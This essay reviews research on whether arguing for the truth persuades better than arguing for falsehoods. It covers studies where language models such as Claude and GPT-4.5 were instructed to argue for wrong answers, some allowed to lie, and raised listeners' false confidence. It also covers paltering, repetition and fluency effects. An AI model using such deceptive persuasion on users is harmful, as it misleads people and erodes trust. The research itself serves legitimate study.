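# Persuasion toward true and false conclusions as a test of truth-tracking procedures

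## The idea that truth has an advantage in argument, and the test built on it

Conversation, debate, reading and time to think all change people's minds, and writers since antiquity have suspected that some of these processes favour true conclusions over false ones. A *truth advantage* is how much more persuasion succeeds when it argues for the true answer than for a false one, other things equal. Language models have made it much easier to measure, because a researcher can tell a model to argue for either answer and run the conversation hundreds of times. One use for the measurement is to decide which ways of changing minds to trust on questions that nobody can check, especially moral ones.

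Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared persuasion toward true and false answers in an online quiz. One item stated, correctly, that Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on a ship named the Beagle, and quiz takers had to mark it true or false. Before answering, some of them chatted with a partner instructed to steer them to "true", and others with a partner instructed to steer them to "false". The partner was either another participant, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. One human partner arguing for "false" claimed that Darwin sailed on the Terrier, that the boat builder had named it after his favourite breed of dog, and that the captain's letters proved it. Claude, arguing for the same answer, claimed that the ship was the Endeavour.

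Each quiz had ten questions, and the partner was randomly assigned a side on each. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones, a gain of about 12 points and a loss of about 15. Human partners raised accuracy to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%, a shift of 7.8 points either way. By this measure, truth had no advantage. But Liu and colleagues also counted how often people chose the answer their partner argued for, which was 88.6% when Claude argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. Most quiz takers would have chosen the right answer anyway, which inflates the second comparison. The first is skewed the other way, because a group already 70% right has less room to improve than to get worse.

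The *persuader* is the person or model arguing for an assigned conclusion, and the *listener* is the person or model whose view may change. The *answer key* is an independent record of which answer is correct. About a third of the questions in Liu and colleagues' pool were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher on a coming day. The answers to these weren't known during the quiz, so the researchers used the two-week trend instead. When they dropped the forecasts, Claude's gains and losses both grew, to about 14 and 19 points.

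### Better judgment or mere persuasion

A *reflection procedure* is any structured way of having people reconsider a judgment, such as giving them time to think, holding a discussion or debate, or having them read arguments. Pollsters, citizens' assemblies and moral philosophers use these procedures when they want people's considered judgments instead of their first reactions. But a procedure that improves judgment and one that merely persuades can look the same to an observer, because in both cases people change their answers, feel surer and can give reasons.

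*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of mere persuasion. The study asked 123 undergraduates 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its volume when it is on the bottom. In an earlier trial run, only 19% had got this right. Each student then discussed five questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. The last discussion was always about a question on which the student had felt unsure, and the model took the opposite side. On that question, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy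 went from 51% to 47%. Anyone who saw only the final answers and confidence ratings would have concluded that the discussion had resolved the students' uncertainty.

Half the listeners started out right, and those who were persuaded switched answers, so accuracy afterwards is 50% plus half the truth advantage (the success rate with true answers minus the rate with false ones). Without a truth advantage, persuasion can change every listener's mind and still leave accuracy at 50%. GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of listeners when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, and accuracy fell to 47%. In a later experiment in the same series, listeners began with 90% confidence on average. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap just short of statistical significance. Accuracy across both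 groups rose from 50% to 61%.

A procedure is *truth-tracking* if it tends to end at the true answer because that answer is true, so that a different truth would have led to a different ending. A rise in accuracy doesn't quite show this. People who discussed the quiz with a truthful Claude got 82.4% right, but the truth came from Claude's instructions. With the opposite instructions, most of the benefit would have turned into harm, as it did for people given the other assignment. We can learn about the conversation itself only by comparing the two assignments.

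### Where the idea comes from

In the first chapter of his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle holds that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so if a court decides wrongly, the speakers on the right side have themselves to blame. This is partly because, he thinks, listeners have a sufficient instinct for the truth and usually arrive at it, and partly because what is true and better is nearly always easier to prove and to believe. He did not think that skill at speaking favoured the right side. The introduction to the English translation *On Rhetoric* (2025) describes him as perhaps the first person to recognise clearly that rhetoric is morally neutral. The two views are consistent if truth has an advantage only between speakers of equal skill, which is the "other things equal" condition in the modern definition.

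John Milton made the best-known statement of the idea in *The Areopagitica* (1644), which asked the English Parliament to reconsider a law, passed the year before, that required a licence to print. He wrote, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" Solomon's *History Speaks* treats this as the classic argument for judging ideas in a marketplace of ideas. Milton's claim covers only encounters that are "free and open", and a licensing law stops them from being either.

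John Stuart Mill wanted the same freedom as Milton but was much less optimistic about truth's prospects without it. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down every time. He thought people are no more zealous for truth than for error, and that enough legal or even social penalties will generally stop either from spreading. On his account, the real advantage of a true opinion is that over the ages somebody will usually rediscover it, until one of the rediscoveries comes at a time when it can survive. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict Milton, whose claim was about a free and open encounter, which persecution prevents. But the advantage Mill describes is much weaker and can take centuries to have an effect.

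The modern version comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2017 essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He was answering two writers who had concluded that facts do not persuade and had recommended gripping documentaries or emotional appeals instead. Alexander replied that anyone can make a gripping documentary. A public health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, the audience will find both films convincing whatever the facts are. He called such methods symmetric weapons, gave violence as the plainest case, and said that people who rely on them can at best win by coincidence. He called logical debate an *asymmetric weapon*, "stronger in the hands of the good guys", because logic done properly can only prove true things.

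He claimed this asymmetry only for ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allowed that those conditions may never occur in real life. He expected debate to work slowly, on people who had chosen to take part, and to win partial victories. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, he raised the possibility that on some issues the asymmetry might favor the false side. Jones and colleagues found small examples of this. Their persuaders had an easier time convincing people that the repeating decimal 0.999… is not equal to 1 than that it is, although the two are equal.

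### Three claims that come apart

People who say that truth has an advantage in argument may mean that true statements are easier to defend, that listeners can detect bad arguments, or that truth wins in the long run. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

How easily a conclusion can be defended depends on the persuader and the material available. Jones and colleagues saw this most clearly with a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. Language models instructed to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of their conversations, presumably because the arithmetic is so easy to lay out. Across all the questions, models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they argued for the false answer and in one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the true one. Arguing for a false answer therefore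 seems to be a real handicap, but a narrow one. No model conceded on 11 of the 30 questions, and GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations on a revised set without the sourdough puzzle.

Persuaders can also use true statements to argue for a false conclusion, or false statements to argue for a true one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. The restriction made the model much less persuasive, but belief in the conspiracies still rose somewhat. The paper attributes this to *paltering*, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. Jones and colleagues found false statements in 35% of the conversations in which a human persuader was arguing for the correct answer, including a claim that Mount Everest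 isn't even a mile tall. For this reason, "truthful persuasion" in this field means arguing for the correct answer and "deceptive persuasion" means arguing for an incorrect one, whether or not each statement is true.

It is harder to tell whether listeners can detect bad arguments, since someone who already knows the answer can resist a false conclusion without spotting a flaw in the argument. Jones and colleagues estimated that models would win over 82% of listeners who were right and 50% confident, but 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Among listeners who were wrong, the same rise in confidence made little difference (83% and 77%). Listeners who were right and confident may have spotted flaws, or they may have relied on solid prior knowledge. Bare hints, which gave an answer and no argument, moved people toward true and false answers about equally (25% and 32%), whereas conversations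 without feedback succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. So something in the exchange of arguments seems to matter. However, each persuader in that comparison was either always right or always wrong, and the gap was small in the first conversation and grew over the next three, so part of it may come from growing suspicion of persuaders who kept arguing for false answers.

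The claim that truth wins in the long run is about whole populations. Whether it holds depends on who gets to speak and how often, whether anyone punishes them for it, and whether a belief gained in one conversation survives the next. Alexander hoped that the errors of many careful people would cancel out, which requires that they err in different directions. In Jones and colleagues' data, 45% of the answers that people held with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so the figure is a poor guide to beliefs in general, but it shows that many people can share the same confident mistake.

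An experiment on belief change can test the first two claims, though mostly together, because it measures how well false conclusions fare when persuaders have to defend them and listeners can push back. Extra comparisons, such as the bare hints or a count of concessions, can partly separate the two. Such an experiment can't test the long-run claim. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, for example, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded people's beliefs immediately afterwards.

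### The two steps of the test

The proposal to use truth advantage as a test of reflection procedures relies on a two-step inference. First, researchers take questions with known answers, randomly assign persuaders to argue for the true or the false answer, put listeners through the procedure, and measure how much more readily they move toward the truth. Second, if listeners do move more readily toward the truth, researchers use the same procedure on a question with no known answer. Persuaders argue each side with equal effort, and researchers treat the side that moves listeners more as the better-supported answer.

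Jones and colleagues point out that a language model arguing for the true answer is usually also arguing for the answer it would give if simply asked. It might succeed because its training inclines it toward that answer, and then the "truth advantage" would vanish on any question where the training was wrong. Their results for human persuaders are somewhat reassuring. When arguing for the truth, people who had originally got the question wrong did about as well (57%) as people who had got it right (55%).

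For anyone interested in ethics or politics, the idea depends on the second step. In the first step, we know from the answer key which side is true, and the experiment shows whether that side persuades better. The second step has no key, so we have to infer the truth from which side persuades better. That inference is legitimate if whatever gave true answers their advantage on canoes and sourdough also operates on the new question and favors the better answer there.

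## Why people might resist false arguments: the argumentative theory of reasoning and epistemic vigilance

The best-developed explanation of why true answers might have an advantage in argument comes from Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, and Hugo Mercier, a psychologist. They think humans evolved to check what others tell them, and evolved to argue because their listeners were checking.

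Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, use *epistemic vigilance* for the mental checks that people apply to what others tell them and to those who tell them. They argue on evolutionary grounds that people have such checks. Humans rely on what others tell them far more than other animals do, and conversation takes effort from both parties, so both must usually benefit. The listener wants information that is true and relevant. The speaker wants to have some effect on the listener, and the message that best achieves this may be true or false. People's interests overlap but rarely coincide, so a speaker will sometimes do best by deceiving. If listeners believed everything, deceivers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and people would stop listening. People talk all the time, so listeners must be placing their trust well enough to benefit on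 average.

Listeners can benefit from communication on average even when many lies succeed. Suppose that nine messages in ten are true, and that a listener gains 1 unit by believing a true message and loses 3 by believing a false one. A listener who believes everything then gains an average of 0.6 units per message (0.9 − 0.3), and would lose on average only if fewer than three messages in four were true. So the case for vigilance depends on what speakers would do if nobody checked. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned this part of the account, and Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest.

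If Sperber is right, vigilance works partly by deterring lies, so it can keep most speakers honest even if listeners catch few lies. Deterrence does little in an experiment where the researcher has told the persuader to argue for the false answer and the persuader and listener will never meet again. For truth to have an advantage there, listeners have to notice something wrong with the false case while hearing it.

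### What listeners check

Some of the checks concern the speaker. Sperber and colleagues say that a reliable informant has to be competent and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share what she knows. Both vary with the topic and the occasion, so you might trust someone about Japanese prints in general but less when she is selling one. By the age of three, children prefer informants who seem kind and who have been right before, and they become much more selective at around four.

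Adults often judge trustworthiness hastily. When Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training and even when the speaker is three years old. Checks on the source are most useful to a listener who knows the speaker's record. They can't favour the true side when listeners know equally little about both persuaders, which is the situation random assignment creates.

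Other checks concern the claim itself. To understand a remark, listeners have to relate it to things they already believe, and Sperber and colleagues argue that this lets them check quickly and with little effort whether it is consistent with those beliefs. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you have to lose some confidence either in Lucy or in Gil's being a doctor. If you think little of Lucy, you ignore her. If you trust her and were never sure about Gil, you correct your belief. If you are confident about both, you have to stop and think. The check covers only the beliefs that the remark brings to mind.

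The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe first and check afterwards, if at all. He taught participants supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", followed each sentence with a signal marking it true or false, and distracted some participants during the signal. The distracted participants later tended to remember the false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had a reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right, people check harder when the answer matters more to them, and someone idly discussing a trivia question online may check very little.

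Checking also gives speakers a reason to offer arguments. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara answers that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Whether Andy has noticed the visits himself or takes Barbara's word for them, he can see that they support her conclusion, so he doesn't have to trust her about the girlfriend. This could give truth an advantage, because a listener who can inspect the link between the premises and the conclusion may find that there isn't one. But inspecting the link doesn't test the premises. The quiz partner who said that the captain's letters proved Darwin had sailed on the Terrier made no error in logic, and a listener who knew nothing about the letters had no belief that contradicted the argument.

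### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

Mercier and Sperber's *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) proposes that people evolved the capacity to reason so that they could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others offer them. This *argumentative theory* is meant to explain why people fail simple logic problems and show a strong confirmation bias, looking for evidence in favour of what they already think. The bias makes it harder to find the truth alone, but it is what you would expect if reasoning evolved to persuade others, because it helps people find arguments for their own views.

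A speaker also loses little by being lazy. She can offer the first reason that comes to mind and look for a better one only if the listener objects. The listener has more to lose, since a bad argument may leave him with a false belief. So we would expect people to hold their own arguments to a lower standard than other people's. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two co-authors, reports a test of this. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported an invalid answer.

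This is why the theory predicts a truth advantage in conversation but not in solitary thought. Someone thinking alone about the canoe puzzle may start with a hunch that the water rises, find reasons for it without examining them closely, and become surer. Extra time doesn't help much. When two people disagree, each looks for reasons on only one side and examines the other's reasons carefully, so together they cover both sides with less work than either would need to do alone. According to Sperber and colleagues, the participants must hold different views and all want to get the answer right. In a group where everyone already agrees, nobody criticizes the shared view, and discussion often makes it more extreme.

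### Groups that find the answer

Much of the evidence comes from a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, now called the selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and know that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, though nothing behind it could break the rule.

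David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the Wason selection task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. *Reasoning as a social competence* points out that groups can do better than any of their members, so they can't merely be copying whoever got it right. A critic could still say that the most confident member usually imposes an answer and usually happens to be right.

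In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether arguments change people's minds when readers aren't told how confident the arguer was. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles, including one about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though most people first think of 10. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant. Students with the wrong answer read an argument for the right one on 40 occasions, and switched on 18 of them. Students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one on 35 occasions, and never switched.

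This contrast doesn't show that people can spot a bad argument, because those who had answered 5 cents had probably already thought of 10 cents and seen why it was wrong. A follow-up experiment with a different puzzle gives better evidence. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Of 50 online participants who said so, 21 changed their answer after reading an argument for each side. Trouche and colleagues then altered the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which made "no way to tell" the correct answer. They showed the same two arguments to 26 people who had given that answer, and only one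 changed it.

Both groups started from the same answer, presumably in most cases by the same shortcut, and read the same words. The argument for "yes" persuaded 42% of them when it was valid and 4% when it was not, so they must have been responding to its logic. But the sample was small, and the argument had been written for a different question, so its flaw was easier to see than it would be in an argument written to deceive.

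Confidence made little difference to whether people gave up a wrong answer. In the main version of this experiment, 166 people started with the usual wrong answer and read one argument against it. The more confident half switched slightly more often (42%) than the less confident half (36%), which is compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that confidence mainly helps people who are right resist persuasion.

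Trouche and colleagues also ran the puzzle with students in Neuchâtel, first alone and then in groups of three to five. After exclusions, 22% of 87 students solved it alone, and 63% did so after discussion. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had started with the right answer. All 11 ended with it, although in four of them someone else had been the most confident. The researchers excluded another group, which had a correct member but ended with a different answer, because it argued that widowers and people in civil unions are neither married nor unmarried. The exclusion seems fair, but the group was an exception to the pattern.

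The students then worked alone on two new puzzles, one with the same logic as the first and one altered so that the answer could not be determined. This tests whether a procedure has improved people's judgment or only persuaded them, since people who simply deferred to someone else will usually fail. Of the 55 students who had ended the discussion with the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. The other 24 had accepted a true conclusion without understanding the reasoning well enough to use it again.

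Earlier research had found arguments less effective. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. Of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong, seven adopted the wrong answer. Other researchers found that people who were alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, often kept quiet. Trouche and colleagues respond that some people guess the right answer to multiple-choice questions, and that lucky guessers shouldn't be expected to explain it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it narrows the claim, because only people who understand the answer can then be expected to persuade others.

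Groups can also improve without exchanging arguments in the ordinary way. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions among participants with conflicting incentives. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups did, which the researchers attributed to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. A group's improvement on the selection task is therefore weak evidence about the effect of arguments. The experiments with printed arguments are stronger evidence because their participants received only an argument.

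### When truth wins and when the majority does

The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin had already worked out when to expect results like these. He distinguished *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer within some verbal or mathematical system, from *judgmental* tasks, which call for evaluative or aesthetic judgments and have no such answer. On intellective tasks, groups often adopt the right answer if even one member has it, a pattern known as "truth wins", whereas on judgmental tasks they usually adopt the majority's view.

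Whether truth or the majority wins makes a large difference to what discussion can do. Suppose each member of a five-person group independently has a 30% chance of being right. If truth wins, the group is right whenever at least one member is, which happens 83% of the time. If the majority wins, the group needs three correct members and is right only 16% of the time. Majority rule is useful when most people are right to begin with, but it amplifies their mistakes when most are wrong.

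Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

- The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic.
- The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes it.
- The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

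These conditions concern the people as well as the problem, so a question can have a known correct answer that isn't demonstrable. For example, nobody can demonstrate the name of Darwin's ship in a chat window; a listener either remembers something relevant or has to decide whom to believe. Groups often rely on confidence for such questions. Asher Koriat (2012) found that for perceptual and general-knowledge questions, he could reproduce the outcome of a discussion just by weighting each member's answer by that person's confidence.

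Even on problems with a demonstrable answer, a group doesn't always settle on the right one when a member has it. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately to infer hidden rules from evidence. The groups found the correct rule about as well as the second-best of the four individuals, but avoided implausible hypotheses as well as the best. Groups seem to reject errors more easily than they recognise correct answers.

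Trouche and colleagues found something similar with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic puzzles, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member ended with the right answer. On a third, only 8 of 13 did. In that puzzle, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He makes €20, but many children thought that he lost €10 when he bought the stamp back and so made only €10 overall. A child could get the right answer by adding and subtracting, and still be unable to tell a confident classmate what was wrong with his reasoning. So a good argument for the true answer may not be enough, and somebody may also have to explain the error in the false one.

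### What vigilance protects

Some critics accept that reasoning may have evolved for argument but point out that people now use it for much else, including planning and serious decisions. Sperber and colleagues agree that people reason alone, and speculate that they do it by imagining an audience or arguing with themselves. This dispute matters less for the truth advantage, which requires only that people treat their own arguments differently from other people's.

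A more damaging objection is that people apply their high standards mainly to arguments they dislike. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't, and each side thought the study that supported its view was better done. Trouche and colleagues think their puzzles avoided this problem because the argument for the right answer was so simple that people understood it before they could think up objections. If so, the result may not carry over to longer arguments or to beliefs that people care about. Mercier and Sperber themselves say that reasoning to defend an opinion can distort people's evaluations and let false beliefs persist.

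Vigilance can also lapse in groups that keep critics out. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers who made dissenters unwelcome, even at officially public meetings, and suggests that its members had shifted from ordinary vigilance to recklessness. Sperber and colleagues are also pessimistic about vigilance toward ideas that spread through whole populations. Although people notice when two acquaintances contradict each other, they rarely notice when a hundred people who agree all got the idea from the same source. They may also believe a claim because it is familiar, without weighing arguments for it.

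Even when it works properly, the content check protects a listener's false beliefs as well as her true ones, because it compares new claims with what she already believes. Suppose listeners switch half the time when an argument contradicts their belief, regardless of the argument's quality, and never switch otherwise. If 70% of them start out right, a persuader arguing for the true answer ends with 85% agreeing with him, and one arguing for the false answer ends with 65%. Truth appears to have a 20-point advantage, though no listener has detected a bad argument. If only 30% start out right, the same behavior gives the false answer a 20-point advantage.

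Iris Levin and Sara Druyan (1993) found a case of this kind, in which discussion made schoolchildren's answers worse on a physics question that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns). Trouche and colleagues doubt that the confident children simply bullied the rest. The children had probably never met the idea of angular speed, and the physics they did know may have supported the wrong answer better than the right one. Throughout history, people have defended wrong physical theories with very good reasons, and a careful listener who knew only what was known at the time could have found those reasons more convincing.

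## Repetition, fluency and confidence: persuasion that ignores truth

Apart from any reasons given for a claim, a listener may come to believe it because she has heard it before, because it is easy to take in, or because the speaker sounds sure. These influences can work whether the claim is true or false, so a reflection procedure that relies mainly on them can change many minds without bringing anyone closer to the truth.

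### Repetition

The *illusory truth effect* is people's tendency to judge a statement truer if they have met it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated it in an experiment, in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They showed students 60 plausible but obscure statements and asked how sure they were that each was true or false. One true statement was that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and one false statement was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The students gave ratings three times, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. Belief in the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while belief in the others stayed the same.

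Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled the results of 51 studies and measured the effect of repetition in two ways. People's ratings of the same statement rose by an average of 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounters. They rated repeated statements 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones. Both figures may be too high, because studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, analysed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs of this bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which means that the average repeated statement gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones.

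The effect differs little between true and false claims. Ye and colleagues estimated it at 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For opinions and meaningless sentences, which can't be scored as true or false, the estimate was 0.31. Paraphrases seemed to work at least as well as exact repetition, although only 16 of the 366 estimates came from paraphrases. A persuader could therefore benefit from restating a conclusion in several messages, even if the wording changes each time. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

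Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the right answer, though psychologists had assumed otherwise. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and three colleagues tested this with statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as one calling the Minotaur the one-eyed giant of Greek mythology. Even participants who later showed they knew the giant was a Cyclops rated the statement truer if they had read it twice than if they had read it once.

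Fazio and her colleagues compared two accounts of how people judge whether a statement is true. On the knowledge-first account, people search their memory and rely on familiarity or guesswork only if the search fails. On the familiarity-first account, people can judge a statement by how familiar it feels before they use what they know. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, analysed what each account implies about people's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

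Suppose a listener can retrieve the relevant fact 60% of the time. If she consults her knowledge before relying on familiarity, she accepts true statements 60 percentage points more often than false ones, however often she has heard them. Repetition affects only the cases in which she doesn't know the answer, and it affects true and false statements equally. But if she relies on familiarity first, and it determines her answer 30% of the time, she uses her knowledge only in the remaining 70% of cases, and the gap shrinks to 42 points (0.7 × 60). So repetition makes people more likely to say "true" on both accounts, but on the familiarity-first account it also makes them worse at telling true from false, which would reduce any truth advantage.

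Fazio and her colleagues' data fitted the familiarity-first account better. However, *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) criticises the version of the knowledge-first model they tested for having more free parameters than the data could determine. It repairs the model and allows for false statements being harder to check against memory. With these changes, the two accounts fit seven existing datasets about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants favoured the knowledge-first account, although even that account fitted the second experiment imperfectly.

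In the first of the new experiments, the effect of repetition was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The response scale can produce this pattern even if knowing that a claim is false does not help people resist repetition.

### How a scale can hide the effect

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that repetition had no effect on absurd statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) showed by simulation how this result could appear even if repetition raised belief in every statement equally.

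In their simulation, each statement has a plausibility score, and people's impressions of it vary randomly around that score. A person answers "true" if her impression is above 0.5. Repetition adds the same amount to everyone's impression of every statement. Suppose it adds 0.2, and impressions have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a statement has a plausibility of 0.5, half of people call it true at first, and about 66% do after repetition. For an absurd statement with a plausibility of −1, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which an ordinary experiment would miss. Repetition moves impressions of both statements equally, but people's answers change only if their impression crosses 0.5.

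Fazio, Rand and Pennycook then asked 503 online participants to rate 40 statements for interest. Immediately afterwards, the participants judged whether each of 80 statements, including those 40, was true. They called 52% of the repeated statements true, compared with 48% of the new ones. The effect was largest for statements that about 53% of people believed. That is well within the margin of error of 50%, where the effect would peak if repetition boosted all statements equally.

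This fits the idea that repetition works equally on plausible and implausible claims, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers averaged over people, and a statement that most people find absurd may seem plausible to a few. Still, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) later found in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* that repetition does raise belief in highly implausible statements. So if a persuader's repetition doesn't seem to raise belief in false claims, we should check whether belief started too close to the bottom of the scale for a change to show.

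### Ease of processing

The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is *processing fluency*, or how easily a person takes in information. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice that a claim feels easy to process but usually don't notice why, and they treat the ease as a sign that the claim is true. This is often reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. People also tend to seek out reliable sources, as *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out, so a claim they have met before may be more likely to be true than one they haven't. But advertisers and persuaders can make a false claim feel easy to process, for instance by repeating it.

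If ease of processing is responsible, other ways of increasing it should also make statements seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with 229 undergraduates and 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones more often. The effect was 0.13 standard deviations, much smaller than the effect of repetition.

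The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied contrast in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

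Repetition may therefore work partly through something other than ease. According to the *referential theory*, a rival explanation, people judge a statement true when the ideas in it connect coherently in their memory, and repetition strengthens those connections. Ye and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible. Either way, the evidence that repetition raises belief is much better than the evidence that an attractive presentation does.

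The colour experiments provide little evidence about the effects of good writing, which does more than make words easy to see. A clear, well-organised argument for a false conclusion is more pleasant to read, but it may also be easier to refute because the reader can see exactly what its claims are. Good writing could help or hurt the false side, depending on whether the reader is looking for mistakes.

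### Stated confidence

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that she is right. It makes sense when speakers honestly report how sure they are and are usually surer when they are right. Suppose that speakers sound confident 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. Speakers are then twice as likely to sound confident when they are right, so a listener who was 50% sure that a speaker was right should become 67% sure if she sounds confident.

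Now suppose a researcher assigns the answers at random and tells every persuader to be as convincing as possible. The persuaders sound certain 80% of the time whether their answer is right or wrong, so their tone carries no information. A listener who hasn't adjusted for this will still go from 50% to 67% confidence, but in whichever answer the persuader was assigned.

Trouche and colleagues found that arguments mattered more than confidence, but they used short puzzles whose solutions people could check. A confident tone probably matters more when listeners can't check the answer.

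Listeners do adjust when they learn that a confident speaker was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and two co-authors (2007) had people judge the credibility of witnesses. A mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it than if she had been hesitant, and afterward the hesitant witness could seem more credible than the confident one. This is sensible, because a confident witness's mistake shows that her confidence is a poor guide, whereas a hesitant witness who makes a mistake has still given an accurate picture of how much she knows.

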